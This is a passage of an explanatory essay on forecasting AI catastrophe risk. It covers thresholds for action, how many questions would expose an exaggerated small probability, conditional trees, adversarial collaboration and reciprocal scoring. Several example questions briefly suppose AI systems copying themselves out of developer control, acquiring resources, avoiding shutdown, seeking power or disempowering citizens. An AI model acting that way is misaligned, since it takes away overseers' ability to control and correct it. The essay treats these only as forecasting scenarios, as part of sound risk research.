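Near-term forecasts can also trigger action, because a government often needs to know only whether a probability is above some threshold. Suppose that preparing for AI systems that help amateurs make biological weapons costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent. Preparing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such systems is above 10%. The survey's 30% for a higher weapons rating was too low, given what happened, but it was above 10%, so a government that acted on it would still have prepared. Disagreement between forecasters matters when their estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold. With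 a threshold of 5%, the experts' 8.6% for the Olympiad would have triggered action, but the superforecasters' 2.3% would not.

Narayanan and Kapoor support this kind of forecasting. They accept that, because milestones are not unique events, someone who has predicted past ones well is likely to predict others well. But they worry that a milestone clear enough to score may mean little. When they wrote, over 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought that definition too weak to matter for policy, and suggested forecasting changes in the labour market or military spending on AI instead, although such outcomes are harder to define and measure. Epoch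 AI's results show that switching can also reduce accuracy, since its forecasters did better on benchmarks than on revenue or public opinion, where they had less data to extrapolate.

Near-term questions can't test the step from capable AI to catastrophe, which is where XPT participants mostly disagree. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Benchmark scores are fairly good proxies for the next year's scores, but nobody has shown that they indicate whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

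### Can a track record expose an exaggerated risk?

A forecaster who habitually exaggerates tiny risks might still have an excellent record. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who puts the risk from AI at 1% and another who puts it at one in a million. They argue that the first forecaster's estimate deserves no extra trust even if she has the better record. She may have predicted everyday events more accurately while overestimating rare ones by a factor of thousands, and they think no scoring rule penalizes that error enough.

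Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or around a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of the better average score. They conclude that such a bias is undetectable in practice.

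The number of questions required is roughly

N = 2.7 × V ÷ d²

where *d* is the average gap between the two forecasters' scores on a question and V is the variance of that gap, which measures how much it swings from question to question. The 2.7 is the square of 1.645, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a 95% chance.

Under the logarithmic score, G loses an average of 0.0025 on each event with a true probability below 1%. Only one event in a hundred is that unlikely, so *d*, averaged over all events, is 0.000025. When the forecasters answer different questions, V is about 0.5, because one may get many near-certain events while the other gets many with even odds. The formula then gives about 2 billion questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's figure is lower because they wanted an order of magnitude and left out the constants.

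When both answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels. On 99 questions out of 100, F and G give identical forecasts and earn identical scores, so the gap is exactly zero. V falls to about 0.000025, and the number of questions falls to

2.7 × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² = 108,000

F and G differ only on the rare events, so nearly all of those questions still don't help compare them. If every question were about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,100 would be enough. The table gives the same calculation for both scores.

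| Test | Questions needed, logarithmic score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each forecaster | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Same questions for both | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same questions, all with a true probability below 1% | about 1,100 | about 800 |

So the number is enormous mostly because the forecasters are scored on different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's set-up resembles websites where people choose what to forecast, but anyone designing a test could give every forecaster the same questions.

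About a thousand rare events are enough to show that G exaggerates. She gives each of 1,100 events a 1% chance, so she expects 11 to happen. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so the expected number is five or six. A bigger exaggeration can be detected with fewer questions. If someone says 1% for events with a true chance of one in a million, 300 questions will almost certainly pass without a single event. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none.

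These figures assume that F knows every true probability and that the events are independent. Real forecasters make other errors, which add noise, so a real test would need more questions. Even so, a list of a few thousand is feasible. At a minute a question, about the pace in Tetlock's nuclear study, 1,100 questions would take 18 hours. Existing records can't replace such a test. The US intelligence tournament, for example, left out events that its designers thought very unlikely.

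Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score pushes forecasters who are unsure of a risk to exaggerate it, reporting a figure near the top of their range, because it penalizes a forecast that is too low far more than one that is too high. But a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she actually believes. Suppose she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best report is the average, about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and fifty times the lower one. That is also the probability that follows from her beliefs, and the one a government should use if it wants to weigh expected deaths. It is too high only if she gives too much credence to the 1%.

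Forecasts of many rare events could show whether someone habitually exaggerates small risks. The questions could cover whether each of several hundred large banks will fail within a year, as well as unusual weather, aircraft accidents and sudden resignations. If a forecaster gave each event a 1% chance and almost none happened, readers would have good reason to suspect that her other small probabilities are too high. If she did well, they would know that she can tell 1% from 0.1% in subjects with plenty of past cases.

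Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection then applies in full. They point out that if someone with a superb record of forecasting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, nobody would believe her, because elections are too unlike alien landings. Similarly, a forecaster could be accurate about banks and storms and badly wrong about AI. Her 10% for AI comes from an argument about how AI systems will behave, and that argument can't be tested by checking whether she was right about bank failures.

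Rare events involving AI, such as an AI system causing a fatal accident or copying itself out of a company's control, would be closer to AI catastrophe. But there are few distinct kinds of such event, and they tend to have the same causes. Many of them may happen together if AI systems turn out to be hard to control, and almost none if they turn out to be easy to control. A thousand questions about them could then be little more informative than a handful. By comparison, three hundred independent questions about banks can resolve within a year, while the question about catastrophe itself gives only one case a year.

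## Do conditional questions or scoring by peers get round the wait?

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 this decade, so researchers have looked for substitutes. One is to tie a long-range estimate to events whose outcomes will be known much sooner. Another is to reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say.

### Splitting an estimate

Let C be an AI catastrophe by 2100, and let X be an event that will either have happened by 2030 or not, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control. Any estimate of C then splits into two parts:

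P(C) = P(C given X) × P(X) + P(C given not X) × P(not X)

Suppose a forecaster gives X a 20% chance. She thinks the risk of catastrophe is 30% if X happens and 5% if it doesn't. Her overall estimate is 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80, or 10%. In 2030 she learns whether X happened and changes her estimate to 30% or 5%.

If her numbers are right, learning whether X happened cuts her expected error by about 11% under the Brier score, or about 14% under the logarithmic score. Her expected Brier score is 0.09 when she forecasts 10%. Once she knows the answer, it is 0.21 if X happened and 0.0475 if it didn't, which averages 0.08 when weighted by the chance of each.

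That improvement depends on the 30% and the 5%, and nobody can check either figure before 2100 unless the catastrophe comes first. Suppose the true risk is 8% if X happens and 5% if it doesn't. If X happens, she will move from 10% to 30%, further from the true 8%. Averaged over both outcomes, her expected error will be about 14% higher than if she had ignored X and stayed at 10%.

A second forecaster could also reach 10% by giving X an 80% chance and putting the risk at 11.25% if X happens and 5% if it doesn't. If X happens, he forecast it better than she did, since he gave it four times her probability. But her estimate of the risk will then be 30% and his 11.25%, and his success with X doesn't show which estimate is right. The long-range judgment now lies in the conditional probabilities rather than in P(C), and it is still untested.

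Splitting estimates at least shows where people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. These two forecasters would find that they agree about a world without X, and could spend their time arguing about a world with it.

### The search for informative early questions

The method needs events that resolve soon and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100. To find such events, the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Each person gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named plausible events that would shift it (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). A conditional tree is a diagram of such events, with the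 updated probability of extinction at the end of each branch. The interviewers offered $1,000 for the best questions.

The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One, called an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", resolves yes if by 2030 AI systems do any of several things to a country's people, such as preventing 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a longer survey, including two popular ones from Metaculus, and later added more.

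A question's rating is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would be expected to remove, measured with the logarithmic score. Event X in the worked example rates about 14%. The table gives average ratings from seven or eight superforecasters, whose estimates of the probability of extinction averaged 0.25%, and from four to six experts, whose group averaged 17%.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
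|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems stop many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Experts judge that pathogens able to cause extinction will soon be feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI causes over a million deaths and the world responds poorly | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
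| Developers shut down a costly AI system that has been seeking power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No AI system is both highly capable and apparently aligned (safely pursuing the goals people intend) | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Even the best question for 2030 would remove, on average, only 3.55% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction and 1.26% of an expert's. Most of the 3.55% comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty and an average of about 0.5% for the other seven. On average, the event would not have changed those seven forecasters' estimates of extinction.

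The experts rated later questions as more informative, with an average of 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070. This makes it harder to shorten the wait, because the experts would learn most from answers that arrive decades from now. The superforecasters' averages hardly differed between the two periods, at 1.2% and 1.5%.

The interviews produced questions for 2030 that superforecasters rated, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. McCaslin and colleagues point out that those sites aren't trying to find questions of this kind. They also warn against relying on the ratings of individual questions because there were so few respondents, and none of the differences between questions was statistically significant.

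The forecasters' estimates were unstable too. Seven superforecasters returned several months later to work through combinations of four events. Two had roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The group's average rose from 0.25% to 0.94%. The researchers suggest that recent events or the exercise itself may have changed the forecasters' minds. The increase was larger than most updates the same people had expected from the questions.

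### When two camps share a question

The answer to a question can change two people's estimates without bringing them closer together. If no capable and apparently aligned AI existed by 2070, the experts would raise their estimates of extinction by half on average, while the superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth. The researchers suspect that the superforecasters would take this as a sign that advanced AI had not arrived, and so was very unlikely to have caused extinction.

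To find questions that would narrow the gap, the institute's 2023 project used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to test their views. It had 11 worried participants and 11 sceptics, and the two groups' median estimates for 2100 were about 20 percentage points apart. Rosenberg, Karger, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) published it in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

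The participants looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the answer to one of the top questions could be expected to close about 5% of the gap between the two camps, or roughly one percentage point out of 20. Neither camp moved far toward the other during the project.

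The camps were much closer about the distant future. When the institute asked about a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement about 2100 may therefore be about how soon things go wrong and which outcomes count, more than whether AI is dangerous. Questions about the next few years can test the pace of AI development, but the participants evidently didn't expect the answers to change their minds much.

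Most of the disagreement remained, which is common when researchers collaborate with their critics. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had tried such collaborations, about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Conditions that never happen

In the worked example, there is an 80% chance that X never happens. If it doesn't, nobody can score the 30% forecast, even in 2100, and forecasting sites cancel the half of the question that depends on X. The superforecaster who would have moved from 0.1% to 10% saw only a 1 in 200 chance that the 10% would ever apply. Forecasters have little reason to think hard about an answer they expect to be cancelled.

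Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened four of the most informative questions to the public, each paired with the question about extinction. The series closes in July 2100, but researchers can check before then whether people change their estimates as they predicted. If a forecaster said in 2024 that some event would double her estimate, and the event happens in 2029, researchers can ask her again. If her estimate hasn't changed, either her conditional forecast was careless or something else has lowered it in the meantime. McCaslin and colleagues plan follow-ups like this as questions resolve in 2030. These would be a useful test of whether forecasters are consistent, but consistent forecasters can still be wrong.

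### "If the policy passes" and "because the policy passed"

Governments want to know whether a policy would reduce the risk. Comparing the forecast chance of catastrophe if the policy passes with the chance if it doesn't can mislead them. Governments often adopt policies because things are going badly, which can make a good policy look harmful.

Suppose AI turns out to be either dangerous or fairly safe, with equal probability. Without a licensing law, the risk of catastrophe is 20% if AI is dangerous and 2% if it is fairly safe, and a law would halve both risks. Dangerous AI causes frightening accidents, so the law has an 80% chance of passing if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it isn't.

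| Question | Risk with the law | Risk without the law |
|---|---|---|
| What is the risk if the law passes, or if it doesn't? | 8.2% | 5.6% |
| What is the risk if someone imposes the law, or blocks it, whatever the circumstances? | 5.5% | 11% |

Only the second row shows the law's effect on the risk. The 8.2% is high because the law is more likely to pass if AI is dangerous, so even a perfect answer to the first row's question would make the law appear to raise the risk by nearly half.

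*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about mask mandates during the Covid-19 pandemic. Deaths could be higher in places with mandates because rising deaths had led to the mandates. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* treats this as an argument against conditional prediction markets.

Karger and colleagues recommend asking forecasters to assume that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else the same. Comparing that forecast with one for the world as it is gives an estimate of the policy's effect. If the question were about a mandate a year away, forecasters would also have to guess how the pandemic would look by then. But if the government doesn't adopt the policy that day, no outcome can settle the forecast, so it has to be scored some other way.

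### Predicting the predictors

Karger and colleagues propose a method called reciprocal scoring. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and split them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median answer, and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the other group to be careful and well informed, her best strategy is to work out the right answer, because they will be trying to do the same. Astral Codex Ten describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer that people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

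Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may settle on an inaccurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who forecast how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say zero without trying, 100 million after a quick search online, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three agree on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. The researchers avoid the problem by assuming that at least one person always does the serious modelling, that the others know this, and that everyone who does it expects the rest to reach the same answer.

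The last assumption is the weak one for AI, because the XPT's experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely about extinction after four months of work. A diligent participant therefore can't assume that the other group will reach her answer if it is diligent too.

The paper's more formal model allows for people who care about the truth as well as the prize. In that case a forecaster's best report is

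report = (α × her own estimate + π × the average she expects from others) ÷ (α + π)

where α is how much she cares about being right and π is the size of the prize. If she expects the others' average to match her own estimate, she reports what she believes. But suppose she believes the risk is 2% and expects the others to say 12%. If she cares equally about truth and prize, she will report 7%. If the prize matters four times as much, she will report 10%. A bigger prize makes people work harder, and it also pulls anyone who disagrees with the crowd closer to it.

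### What the tests showed

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online, plus 17 superforecasters, to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including Covid-19 cases, the price of oil and the temperature in New York. They randomly divided the online recruits into three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for being close to the outcome, and people in the second could win it for being close to the superforecasters' answers. In the third, the control group, prizes went to people drawn at random.

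The table shows each group's median score, in standard deviations relative to the control group's average. Lower scores are better. The "full range" score also covers each person's high and low estimates.

| Group | People | Central forecast | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, random prizes | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Rewarded for matching the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching the superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
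| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Both kinds of reward worked better than no reward. They worked equally well on the central forecast, and the reciprocal group did slightly worse on the full range. This supports the claim that people try to be accurate when they are rewarded for matching a good panel's forecasts. But the panel was good because superforecasters are accurate over a few weeks, and the experiment didn't test a panel that knew little.

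The researchers then applied the method to Covid-19 policy. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of the disease in 2020 and 2021. They also estimated 2020 deaths under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies, assuming each took effect immediately nationwide, and 2021 deaths under some of them. The teams worked for two weeks without contact with each other, and each person's bonus depended on how close their estimates were to the other team's median.

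The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for 2021. They thought a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives in 2020, over 40,000. They ranked a $20 billion prize for a vaccine last for that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the small benefit from banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues think the difference may be because the order in their question was stricter than most real ones.

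The forecasts of total deaths were much worse. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted the true figure for 2021 would probably have earned a smaller bonus than one who said 110,000, because the bonus rewarded agreement with the other team. The policy ranking could still be sound, since it depends on differences between forecasts, but agreement between two isolated teams didn't guarantee accuracy.

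### Can shared error become the target?

Isolating the teams stops them from copying each other, but they can still read the same articles. If everyone's evidence overstates or understates the risk by the same amount, adding forecasters and raising the prize will make the median more precise but no closer to the truth. Nobody would discover the error for decades, because no catastrophe question will resolve before then.

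A published median makes this worse. A participant in a new tournament could look up the XPT's median figures for extinction by 2100 and repeat them, expecting many others to do the same. This is the "quick search" answer from the pandemic example. Old estimates would then persist and seem to have been confirmed.

The XPT reduced one of these problems by asking participants for their own estimates and, separately, for predictions of what others would say. Someone who disagreed with the crowd could give an honest estimate and still try to predict the crowd. The scores for predicting others are still hard to interpret, though. Participants who gave low estimates of risk tended to predict others better, and *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counted this in their favour. But suppose most participants say about 1%, and everyone assumes that others think roughly as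 they do. Those who believe 1% will then predict the group much better than those who believe 20%, whichever of them is right about the risk.

In reply to some of these objections, Karger and colleagues argue that people won't expect a panel to be biased if its members have strong records, since superforecasters have been well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. That is a good answer for questions about next month, but nobody has a record to rely on for questions about 2100.

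Their answer about private information also works better for some topics than others. A forecaster who has found an obscure report might leave it out of her forecast because she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. The researchers calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the report, there is a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if the information is an unpublished test result inside an AI company, each person's chance of finding it might be 1%, and the chance that they all miss it would be about 60%.

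To prevent laziness and cheating, Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, requiring people to explain their reasoning, and using more than two teams. After the Covid-19 exercise, they asked participants anonymously whether they had reported their true beliefs. Of the 19 who finished the survey, 12 said they always had and seven said they sometimes hadn't. Those seven estimated that their answers differed from their true beliefs by an average of only 15%. The participants were experienced forecasters and the two teams mostly agreed about Covid-19, so the temptation to misreport may be stronger with AI.

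Another version of the method avoids relying on a single panel. Scoblic and colleagues, whose work Karger and colleagues discuss, identified four schools of thought about China and proposed judging forecasters by how well they predict each school's answers. For AI, sceptics would have to predict the worried experts' estimates, and worried experts would have to predict the sceptics'. Someone who does this well must understand both sides, but her score doesn't depend on which side she takes or whether she is right about AI.

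In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues present reciprocal scoring as a supplement to scoring against outcomes. They argue that even if the gains in information were modest and limited to the next one to five years, the expected number of lives saved would be massive. That may be true, but organisers can usually wait that long and score the forecasts against outcomes. Over such short periods, reciprocal scoring is most useful for comparing policies, because nobody can observe what the rejected ones would have done.
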